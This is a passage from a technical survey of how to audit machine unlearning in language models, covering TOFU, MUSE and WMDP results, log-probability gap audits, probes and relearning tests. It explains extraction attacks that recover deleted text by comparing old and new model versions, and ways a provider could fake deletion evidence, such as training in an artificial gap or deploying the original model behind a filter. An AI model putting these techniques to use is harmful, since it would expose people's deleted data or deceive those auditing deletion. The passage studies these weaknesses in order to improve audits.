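The new formula can't explain all of the improvement. When a score rises, $Q' = 2Q/(1+Q)$, and when it falls, $Q'$ is below 1, the value under the old formula. An average $Q$ of 0.48 therefore allows an average $Q'$ of at most about 0.65 on the same models. The rest must come from different models or different measurements. One likely cause is that Dorna and colleagues quantised only models unlearned at their lowest learning rate, where rounding does the most damage, while the later study also included models with larger weight changes. If so, confidence-based metrics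 may be fairly stable under quantisation for most unlearned models but very unstable for the gently unlearned ones, which providers would most like to use.

UDS has some advantages in this comparison. Its creators also chose the new robustness formula, and it uses both the original and the retrained model, unlike plain loss and the truth ratio. Some membership scores also used the retrained model and still did much worse, so access to that model doesn't fully explain UDS's better result. Clipping the score hides over-unlearning, since a model pushed far beyond the retrained one still scores 1. UDS also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

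If no retrained model is available, the auditor can skip step 1 and average the falls from step 3. This ranked the 150 models almost identically to the full score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. However, the average has no fixed maximum, so it can show that one model has forgotten more than another but not whether either has forgotten enough. Lee, Kim and Jo found that a cut-off of 0.77 on the full score best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them.

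### How far the rankings carry over

The ranking of metrics changes with the model and the data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test of 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The truth ratio, one of the most faithful metrics on TOFU, had a faithfulness of 0.81, behind plain probability at 0.92. Its relearning score, a major weakness on TOFU, was 0.99. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a retrained model was the most faithful metric, at 0.99, while Min-K%++, at 0.59, was close to guessing. The best metric overall was BLEU, which like ROUGE counts overlapping words.

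Combining metrics doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues merged eight measures of forgetting into one score from 0 to 1. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.687 and the retrained model scored 0.696, so the combined score alone hardly distinguishes them. Plain gradient difference, an approximate method, scored well above both, at 0.781.

Even on TOFU, small differences between metrics mean little. The 2025 and 2026 studies used the same base model and the same design for their 60 models, but the faithfulness of ROUGE was 0.79 in one and 0.72 in the other. The faithfulness of exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly, was 0.90 and 0.82. The 30 models in each group also have limited variety, because they come from three datasets and otherwise differ only in learning rate and training length.

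The result can also depend on which texts are tested. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated substitute sentences for texts that a model had unlearned and applied seven metrics to both. The substitutes could score as less well forgotten than the forget set, so passing on the exact texts did not mean passing on related ones.

All these tests use invented facts, which makes them cleaner than a real deletion request. In TOFU, a model has the facts about an author if and only if it trained on them, so researchers can sort models into two groups without error. But facts about a real person may appear in other documents that the provider keeps. The tests also used models whose training ended with five or ten passes over the facts. A faithfulness of 0.93 on TOFU is therefore weak evidence of how well a metric would work on a text that appeared once in pretraining, where membership tests barely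 beat guessing. Lee, Kim and Jo checked that UDS orders models correctly at 3 and 8 billion parameters, but they compared the 20 metrics only at 1 billion.

### From 400 questions to one

The faithfulness figures are much better than most results for single texts because they measure something easier. Each of the 60 models gets one score, averaged over up to 400 questions, which removes most of the noise. In an invented example, training on a fact raises a metric by 0.2 on each question, while the score for any one question varies between models with a standard deviation of 1. A test on one question then has an AUC of about 0.56. If the variation is independent across questions, the average of 400 has a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the AUC rises to 0.998. A metric with almost perfect faithfulness on a forget set can therefore be nearly useless to a customer who wants to know about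 one record.

UDS produces a score for each question, and the scores can differ widely within one model. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors. Yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, whereas names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions all averaged below 0.05. The model's overall score of 0.076 is fairly close to the scores for the large majority of questions but far below the average for the 21 yes-or-no questions.

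These single-question scores have not gone through the test that the averages passed, although the existing models would allow it. Lee, Kim and Jo scored a model trained on only 10 of the 20 authors in the forget set. Its average UDS was 0.496, almost exactly the share of questions it had not seen. That average could mean that the 200 unseen questions scored near 1 and the 200 seen ones near 0, which would make UDS an excellent sample-level audit, or that every question scored about 0.5. Counting how often an unseen question scores above a seen one within that model would show which is closer to the truth.

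## Audits that compare a language model before and after unlearning

A provider that uses approximate unlearning usually has no retrained model for comparison, but it does have the original. Tiwary and colleagues built an audit that uses the original to measure how much less probable a deleted text has become and to check whether retained texts have changed less. This is the most direct use of a confidence gap between forgotten and retained texts in language models. The audit separates deleted from retained texts very well on TOFU and less well on MUSE. However, a provider can produce a large gap without deleting the information from the model that answers its users.

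### The fall in log-probability

Take a question $x$ whose correct answer has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The gap at one token is its log-probability in the original model minus its log-probability in the unlearned model, and the score $G$ is the average over the answer:

$$g_t = \log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

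This is the before–after gap on a logarithmic scale. Here is an invented answer of three tokens:

| Token | Original model | Unlearned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| historical | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| fiction | 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| novels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average, $G$ | | | 1.00 |

A $G$ of 1 means confidence per token has fallen by a factor of $e$, in this case from 0.71 to 0.26. The chance of generating the whole answer has dropped from 36% to 1.8%.

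Tiwary and colleagues define auditability as the AUC with which $G$ separates the forget set from the retain set. It is the chance that a random answer from the forget set has lost more log-probability than a random answer from the retain set. If the provider leaves the model unchanged, every gap is zero and the AUC is 0.5, so the provider has to show a change. This is an advantage over audits that count a failed membership attack as a successful deletion. Shrishak objected that a well-built model passes those audits anyway, and *SMI* (2026) warns that failed attacks can create an illusion of forgetting.

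Researchers usually judge unlearning by how much the model has forgotten, how much it has retained, and how little it leaks about which data the provider deleted. Tiwary and colleagues argue that none of these gives a customer evidence that the provider honoured her deletion request, and they propose auditability as a fourth criterion. Auditability differs from leakage in who measures it. The provider has the models from before and after unlearning and compares deleted data with retained data. An attacker sees only the deployed model and compares its answers about deleted data with its answers to other questions. In principle, the provider can therefore detect a signal that the attacker cannot.

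### How well the gap separates deleted from retained answers

The study covers eleven approximate unlearning methods, including reversed training, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SatImp. For TOFU, Tiwary and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For MUSE, they used Llama 2 7B, which they first fine-tuned on questions and answers about the books and news articles. Both audits score short answers rather than whole documents, so averaging dilutes the important tokens less than it would in a long email.

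With the 8-billion-parameter model on TOFU, the average AUC was 0.996 for removing two authors, 0.939 for ten and 0.944 for 20. Eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.999 when removing 20 authors. The averages on MUSE were lower, at 0.846 for the news articles and 0.812 for the books. The forget and retain sets in MUSE share names, phrasing and themes, which may make it harder to lower the probability of one set without also lowering that of the other. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, the average for removing 20 targets was 0.911 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.819 with the 3-billion-parameter model.

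The next table gives individual results, which show more clearly what the AUC measures. "Forgotten" is the share of an answer's content words, excluding those already in the question, that the unlearned model failed to reproduce. "Retained" is the share it reproduced when asked about the data it was supposed to keep.

| Method | Test | Forgotten | Retained | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | TOFU, 20 authors, 8B | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
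| RMU | MUSE Books, 7B | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.529 |
| Reversed training | TOFU, 10 authors, 8B | 0.024 | 0.991 | 0.697 |
| Reversed training | TOFU, 2 authors, 8B | 0.275 | 0.992 | 0.983 |

On MUSE Books, RMU left the model unable to answer questions about either the deleted or the retained material. Both kinds of answer had presumably become less probable to a similar degree, so the gap hardly separated them. A low AUC is the right result for a deletion that wasn't selective, so this case doesn't support the conclusion Tiwary and colleagues draw from such results, that a method can forget well and still be impossible to audit. Low scores are quite informative, because every AUC below 0.7 on TOFU and MUSE came from a model that had forgotten less than half of what it should or had retained clearly less than the best method did.

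A high AUC is less informative about forgetting than a low one. After reversed training on two authors, the AUC was 0.983, but the model still reproduced almost three quarters of the content words it was supposed to forget. The AUC does not measure the size of the gaps in confidence, so it would be 1 even if confidence fell by only 10% on every answer the model was meant to forget, as long as it fell by less on every answer it was meant to retain.

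A method can also give different results on different models. For the same 20 authors, SatImp had an AUC of 1.000 on the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.755 on the one with 3 billion. A provider can't assume a method that worked in a published test will leave a clear gap in its own model.

### Choosing the statistic

Tiwary and colleagues tried three other scores. Two, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, measure how much the two models' predictions differ over the whole vocabulary. The third is the change in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They expected entropy to rise on forgotten answers because the model should become less certain.

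For gradient difference, the AUC was 1.0 with log-probability and with both divergences, but 0.0 with entropy. An AUC of 0 also means the two sets are perfectly separated, but in the opposite direction. In the sample outputs, the model answered questions about deleted authors by repeating the word "Literature" 200 times, so it had probably become very certain of a wrong token, which would explain the reversal. A provider that had committed in advance to the entropy test would have concluded that the retained answers had changed and the deleted ones had not.

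The published AUC is the best of the four for each method, model size and forget set, chosen using the same data that produced the score. A provider could choose the same way, because it knows which texts belong to which set, but a customer would then have to trust a test that the provider picked because it gave the best result. Judging a customer's own record also requires a threshold for $G$, and the right threshold may change with every unlearning run.

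### Training the gap into the model

To help methods that leave no clear gap, Tiwary and colleagues propose GapWiden, an extra round of training after unlearning. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\max(0,\ m - G)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(g_t)\Big].$$

The first term penalises any forgotten answer whose gap is smaller than a margin $m$, which they set to 6. In the second term, the penalty $h$ grows as the gap at a retained token moves away from zero in either direction. They applied GapWiden only to methods with an AUC below 0.95 on TOFU, and to all eleven methods on MUSE. It raised the AUC of reversed training from 0.623 to 1.000 for 20 authors with the 8-billion-parameter model, and brought the average AUC on each part of MUSE above 0.99.

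The scores rise because GapWiden trains the model directly on the audit statistic. Tiwary and colleagues write that they are injecting the signal "rather than hoping for it to emerge". A high AUC after such training shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the model has forgotten the data, because the provider could use the same procedure to create a gap for a text that was never in the training data.

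The size of the gap is also unlike what retraining would produce. A gap of 6 lowers the confidence per token by a factor of about 400. These invented cases compare it with two honest deletions:

| Case | Confidence before | Confidence after | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer learned in fine-tuning, then full retraining | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Same answer, after training to the margin | 0.90 | 0.002 | 6.00 |
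| Email read once in pretraining, then full retraining | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The second model has the largest gap, but its confidence is far below that of the retrained model, which would be a failure under MUSE's PrivLeak metric. In tests with CEU, which suppresses the correct tokens of an answer, a larger margin made the model forget more and retain less, but the AUC stayed close to 1, so the AUC can't be used to choose the right margin.

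The last row shows the harder problem for a provider acting in good faith. Pretraining on a single copy of a text barely changes a model's confidence in that text, so a model retrained without it would have nearly the same confidence. Random differences between the two training runs could easily be larger than 0.03. A provider that retrained the whole model at great expense might therefore have no gap to show the customer, while a provider that used GapWiden would have a large one.

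### The system that hides the gap

GapWiden makes it easier for attackers to recognise deleted data. Tiwary and colleagues tested an attacker who reads only the model's answers and looks for signs of unlearning, such as refusals, "I don't know" phrases and repeated text. The attacker compares answers about the deleted authors with answers about made-up authors who appear in none of the data. Before GapWiden, the attacker's advantage, measured as the distance of the AUC from 0.5, was 0.11 against CEU and 0.10 against reversed training. With GapWiden, it rose to 0.26 and 0.30.

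Their solution, GapVeil, filters the answers in four steps:

1. The *original* model drafts an answer.
2. The system runs the draft through both models and calculates its gap.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
4. Otherwise the system bans the content words of the rejected draft, and the original model tries again, up to three more times. If no draft passes, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

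A large gap is meant to mark a draft as containing deleted information, since the original model assigns the draft a high probability and the unlearned model doesn't. On TOFU, this filtering also solves the problem of damaged models, because an undamaged model now generates the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 20 deleted authors, the average retention score rose from 0.631 to 0.955. On the MUSE news articles, the score fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The filter often rejected correct answers about retained articles, which Tiwary and colleagues attribute to overlap between the retained and deleted sets.

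However, GapVeil undermines the claim of deletion. The model that writes the answers is the original one, trained on the customer's data and unchanged since. The unlearned model only screens its drafts. If an auditor measured the original model's token probabilities, the before–after gap would be exactly zero. By Shrishak's standard, the company must also delete the data's influence on the model, but this system still answers with a model that retains it.

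Tiwary and colleagues similarly criticise other filtering methods for producing no unlearned weights that a provider could audit. GapVeil has unlearned weights, but the evidence and the answers come from different models.

In one example, the original model described the invented author Hina Ameen as a geology faculty member at the University of Karachi. After CEU, the model gave almost the same sentence. The full system answered that she was not tied to any educational institution. Other versions of the system described her as an adjunct lecturer elsewhere or replied that the details were unavailable. A retrained model might also have guessed wrongly, so a false answer isn't necessarily a failure of unlearning. But a real person who asked a company to delete her employment record may not be happy with a false one in its place.

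The filter makes the attacker's task harder, though not as hard as the main results suggest. The leakage score in those results is

$$\min\big(2\,(1-\text{AUC}),\ 1\big),$$

where 1 means no leak. By this measure the full system averaged 0.993 on TOFU with 20 deleted authors and the 8-billion-parameter model. But the formula gives full marks to any AUC below 0.5, although an attacker who finds an AUC of 0.39 can simply reverse the rule and get 0.61. When Tiwary and colleagues corrected for this in a separate test, the attacker's advantage with GapVeil was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all methods. That is a clear improvement for gradient difference, which had started at 0.37, but none for the quietest methods, which had started at about 0.10.

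### What the two versions reveal together

The same difference in log-probability that serves as evidence for the provider can help an attacker recover the deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, demonstrated this even for exact unlearning. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted text and has token probabilities from the model before and after the deletion. At each step, the attacker scores every possible next token $v$ by

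$$\log q(v) = \log p_{\text{after}}(v) + w\,\big(\log p_{\text{before}}(v) - \log p_{\text{after}}(v)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the gap $g_t$ from the audit, calculated for every candidate token instead of only the correct one. With $w = 1$, the formula gives back the original model. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the deletion changed.

Suppose the original model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "flu" 0.50 in a patient's record, and the retrained model gives them 0.10 and 0.50. An attacker using only the original model would choose "flu". With $w = 2$, the scores are proportional to $0.40^2/0.10 = 1.6$ for "asthma" and $0.50^2/0.50 = 0.5$ for "flu", so the attacker chooses "asthma". To avoid generating nonsense, the attacker considers only tokens that are at least slightly plausible under the original model.

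Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on each dataset and then fine-tuned the pretrained model again without 10% of the data. The table shows the share of deleted texts whose second half the attacker recovered word for word.

| Dataset and model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
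| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Someone with only the retrained model can learn almost nothing about the texts, so retraining protects the customer from anyone who never had the old version. Anyone who kept the old version could already extract many of the texts, and can extract more once the new one is released. This gain was smaller when the original model had trained for more passes and memorised the texts more thoroughly.

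This matters most for open models, because users often keep earlier versions. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that their method, GapWiden, would carry severe privacy risks in open models, since it deliberately enlarges the difference that such an attack uses. They assume that the provider keeps both sets of weights secret.

### Traces in the unlearned model alone

An attacker can sometimes recognise unlearning without the earlier version of the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether a language model's output came from its original or its unlearned version. They used the unlearning methods RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge, and collected responses to questions from WMDP, which tests that knowledge, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each classifier received either the text of the responses or the model's activations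 just before it computes the token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90% even on questions unrelated to the deleted knowledge. That figure doesn't apply to every setting. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a list of benchmark results, gives these accuracies for RMU:

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% |
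| Yi-34B | 96% |

According to Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, these numbers come from classifying the text of the responses, and the 54% for Zephyr-7B is close to guessing. When the classifier used activations instead, accuracy was generally above 90%. NPO changes a model's behaviour more broadly, and the classifier recognised it from Zephyr's text at least 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but the four models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the differences.

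The classifier's performance also depended on the questions used to train it. According to Papernotes, a classifier trained only on questions about the deleted knowledge reached 95% on such questions for Llama 3.1 8B but 52% on MMLU. Adding ordinary questions to the training data raised the MMLU figure to 79%. To train such a classifier, an attacker would need the original and unlearned versions of some model, and classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly to other models.

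Detecting that a model has unlearned something is less harmful to the customer than detecting that it unlearned her data. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks could identify the unlearned data itself. Across 258 models and four unlearning methods, the attacks identified examples from the forget set with 99% accuracy in the best case. Mou describes attacks based on gradients as well as on loss, and an attacker needs the model's weights to calculate gradients.

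Such traces are evidence that the unlearned model is not equivalent to a retrained one. A retrained model has never gone through an unlearning procedure, so it should behave on the forget set as it does on any other unseen text. If a detector reliably picks out the forgotten texts, the provider has changed the model in a way that retraining would not have. An auditor can't tell from the traces how much of the deleted information remains.

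### Who can run such an audit

The log-probability audit takes little computing. The provider runs each text once through both models and needs no shadow models or retraining. It doesn't even have to keep the original model for this purpose. It can record the token probabilities of the customer's text before unlearning, along with those of some retained texts, and compare them with the new model's probabilities later. (GapVeil is different, because it needs the original model for every answer.)

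Other kinds of evidence require different access:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Before–after gap | the texts, and their token probabilities in both models |
| IAM | the same for the customer's text, plus a shadow model |
| Unlearning Depth Score | activations inside the original, unlearned and, in its full form, retrained models |
| Detection of unlearning traces | the model's responses or activations, and examples to train a detector on |
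| Replay of the training record | saved weights, training data and the rule for each update |

A regulator with legal powers could ask for any of these. A customer usually has only her own text and access to the public service. She could run a crude before-and-after audit if the service returned token probabilities for text she supplies, she had recorded them before asking for deletion, and she had some retained texts for comparison. But the same interface would also allow the attack of Wu and colleagues, because a stranger could have recorded the same probabilities.

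A customer who can't check the before–after gap independently has to trust the provider's calculation. Xue and colleagues point out that most machine learning services run on servers that outsiders can't inspect, and that a provider could choose to present only the tests it passes. A dishonest provider could also calculate a perfect gap score on an unlearned model and keep deploying the original, because nothing in the score ties it to the deployed model.

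Some proposed audits verify the unlearning procedure instead of the model's behaviour. In the proof-of-unlearning scheme that Xue and colleagues describe, the provider saves the weights, data and update rule for every step of retraining. An auditor repeats the steps and checks that each one produces the saved weights within a small tolerance and that none of them used the forget set. This would work even for a text that left no measurable trace, because it doesn't rely on confidence. However, a provider can forge the record by swapping data points for others that produce similar updates.

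Secure hardware can make such forgery harder by running the training in a protected part of the processor. Alternatively, the provider can supply a short cryptographic proof that it carried out the computation correctly, which the customer can check without repeating the training. Researchers have tested such proofs on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. Xue and colleagues consider the amount of computation both approaches require a significant obstacle to practical use, and a large language model would require far more.

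The experiments on language models all took place under laboratory conditions. Tiwary and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used openly available models and mostly benchmark data, so they knew exactly which texts were in the forget set. None of the experiments involved a deletion that a company had made in a deployed model at a customer's request, so they don't show whether any provider has given a customer such evidence, or how reliable the gap would be if one did.

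## Tests for information that low confidence conceals

A language model's confidence in a text depends on the last step of its calculation, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. Unlearning can lower those probabilities by removing information or by stopping the last step from using it. Researchers have found information that the outputs no longer revealed, both in tests of image classifiers and by activation patching in language models. They also look for it by training the unlearned model a little further, reading its activations, changing the text slightly, or asking for the same fact in another language. Some of these tests give good evidence that unlearned models retain information, but others may detect only damage from unlearning or information that the test itself supplied.

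### How a model can retain an answer without giving it

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one number in the activations is 2 if the answer to a question is 2005 and −2 if it is 2004, and the output layer adds this number to every token's score. The model then gives the same probabilities in both cases, but anyone who reads the activations can tell which year is right.

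Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $R$ the activations just before the output layer, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. The answer moves the activations along some direction to an average position $\mu_S$, with random variation of variance $\tau^2$ around it. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unequally a movement in this direction changes the tokens' scores. Under some assumptions about the random variation,

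$$I(S;R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out the positions for different answers are. Only the second bound contains $\varepsilon$. Changing the output layer can therefore bring the leak in the output down to zero while the activations hold as much information as before. (For a finite list of answers $N(\mu_S)$ is zero, so the first bound is empty, but the example with the two years shows that the conclusion still holds.) The theorem proves that such a model can exist. Whether unlearning produces one is a question for experiments.

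### Relearning, and the objection that the test teaches the model

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether the forgotten information returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe a result from earlier research on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 29.9% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After further training on only five retained samples, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%.

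Five samples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, which suggests that RMU had left the knowledge in place. However, Feng and colleagues argue that such tests are often inconclusive, because they can teach the model new information or exploit accidental patterns in the data.

They demonstrated the second problem on TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of its 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never been trained on those facts, and facts about one author should not help answer questions about another. The invented authors probably share patterns, such as names that hint at a birthplace. A relearning test that trains on retained authors could therefore raise the score on forgotten ones even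 if unlearning had been perfect.

Prompts can also add information. Earlier researchers had searched for and found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have contained those answers.

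This shows only that the prompt was long enough to hold the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the prompt could have picked up the answers to all the others. A second experiment is more persuasive. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions, used it to find a prompt, and gave that prompt to the ordinary version of the model, which had neither trained on the questions nor unlearned anything. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the gain may still have come from biology the model had learned in pretraining, but a higher score after such a prompt clearly isn't proof of failed unlearning.

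The answer format can also change the result. With one optimised prompt, an unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of the questions but wrote out the right answer for only 26.3%. Relearning usually took fewer samples when the new training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning, so a test in the wrong format may understate what remains or find nothing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentences with the same form but different subjects brought back forgotten answers, while sentences on the same subject in a different form did not.

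Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, *minimal information injection*, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and the tester should state how much it could have added. The second, *downstream task awareness*, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form answers, and the tester should report the leakage for each format. They also recommend memorisation tests as a one-sided check, which can show that unlearning has failed, if the model still reproduces a training text, but can't show that it has succeeded.

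The relearning results of Reisizadeh and colleagues show why the first principle matters. They trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of MUSE's news articles, then measured word-for-word overlap on the forget set. The original model scored 56.3. A model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, went from 13.9 to 78.9, and one unlearned with gradient difference went from 22.5 to 73.2. Both ended up well above the original, so some of their gain must have come from new learning. The model unlearned with NPO rose from 0.3 to 41.5, which could be recovered memory, new learning or both.

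### Relearning with a retrained model as a control

The best answer to this objection is to give a retrained model the same extra training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did this on TOFU. The table shows extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself, for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over three forget-set sizes.

| Model | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
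|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Reversed training | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The third column is the most informative because the extra training contained none of the forgotten answers. The retrained model didn't improve after this training, so patterns shared between authors can't explain why the unlearned models did. The unlearned models must have retained information about the forgotten authors. Extraction strength also requires the exact words of the answer, which are much harder to guess than one of four letters.

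The evidence was less consistent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Extra training on retained data alone raised RMU's score only from 0.054 to 0.123, while the retrained model's score rose from 0.064 to 0.071. When the extra training included forgotten data, RMU reached 0.755 and the retrained model 0.082. That training included the answers, but the retrained model learned almost nothing from it.

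A relearning test can also miss information because unlearning has broken the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning test to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP, whereas models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiments, removing selected weights kept extraction strength at about 0.10 even after training on forgotten data, but the model's general performance was 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model. It is hard to tell how much of its resistance to relearning comes from this damage.

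Testers can add less information to a model if they train it on some forgotten facts and test it on others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used this approach to test JensUn, an unlearning method. After 200 steps of training on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it correctly answered 9. An ordinary relearning test also measures performance on the supplied facts, so it would have made the model seem to remember much more.

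### Reading answers from the activations

Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked for information without changing the unlearned model's own weights. At each layer, they trained a probe, a new output layer that turns that layer's activations into text. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
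| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | whether the generated answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE, news | Llama 2 7B | gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | overlap with the article or the correct answer |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | grade from 1 to 4 by a language model |

SURE aims to withstand quantisation, and SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. On all three benchmarks, probes at some layers recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. On MUSE, for example, the model was asked after NPO what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. It answered 2004, while a probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

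Results for RMU depended strongly on the test format. On the multiple-choice version of WMDP, RMU appeared to remove more information than SimNPO or NPO, with an accuracy of 31.2% compared with 41.6% and 42.5%. But RMU leaked substantially more than the other two when a probe could generate free text. Earlier tests with linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had found little in models unlearned with RMU. A probe that detects nothing may therefore be too simple, or may be testing for the information in the wrong form.

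These probes do badly on minimal information injection because the output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights and the probes were trained on other parts of the same forget set. On TOFU, a probe trained on most of an author's answers might predict the rest from the author's country or genre. This is a weaker explanation when a probe trained on some news articles recovers the wording of another, although overlap scores also count common words.

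Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train the same probes on a retrained model, which would have shown how much of the probes' scores came from guessing. In the original MUSE study, a retrained model scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never seen, so a probe score above zero doesn't by itself show that information was retained. The results make it likely that some was, but we can't tell how much without this comparison.

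PARS, the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, trains the model to resist such probes, but it has a related problem. On TOFU it lowered the Min-K%++ score to −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but a model retrained without the texts would hardly assign them such low probability, so this looks like the overshooting that MUSE penalises.

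### Information shared by the original and the unlearned model

A probe that recognises forgotten texts in an unlearned model may be using information retained from before unlearning or traces of the unlearning itself. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) try to isolate the retained information by comparing the model before and after unlearning.

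Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations of the original and the unlearned model on that text. Partial information decomposition splits what each model reveals about $Y$ into a part unique to that model and a part that both share:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{unique}}^{U} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

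Goel and colleagues call the shared part, or redundancy, residual knowledge. The part unique to the original model is the information that unlearning removed. These equations don't determine the shared part, so it needs its own definition:

$$I_{\text{shared}} = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big] \quad \text{subject to } f_1(B) = f_2(U).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are linear probes on the final layer of each model, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the activations, and the other two terms are the probes' average losses. In practice, training penalises the probes whenever they disagree. If half of the texts belong to the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If both probes always give the correct label a probability of 0.8, each has a loss of 0.32 bits, so the models share 0.68 bits.

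The next table gives the shared information on TOFU, in bits.

| Model | Reversed training | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, 9B | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The retrained models serve as a control. If the probe could recognise forgotten questions by their subject alone, the retrained models should also have scored well above zero.

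The measure also predicts how well attacks recover forgotten information. Across models, datasets and unlearning methods, its correlation with the success of relearning was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for Min-K%++. For an attack that alters the activations instead of the weights, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.56 for the measure and 0.24 to 0.44 for Min-K%++. Because a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation, the measure is useful as a warning but is a poor substitute for running the attack.

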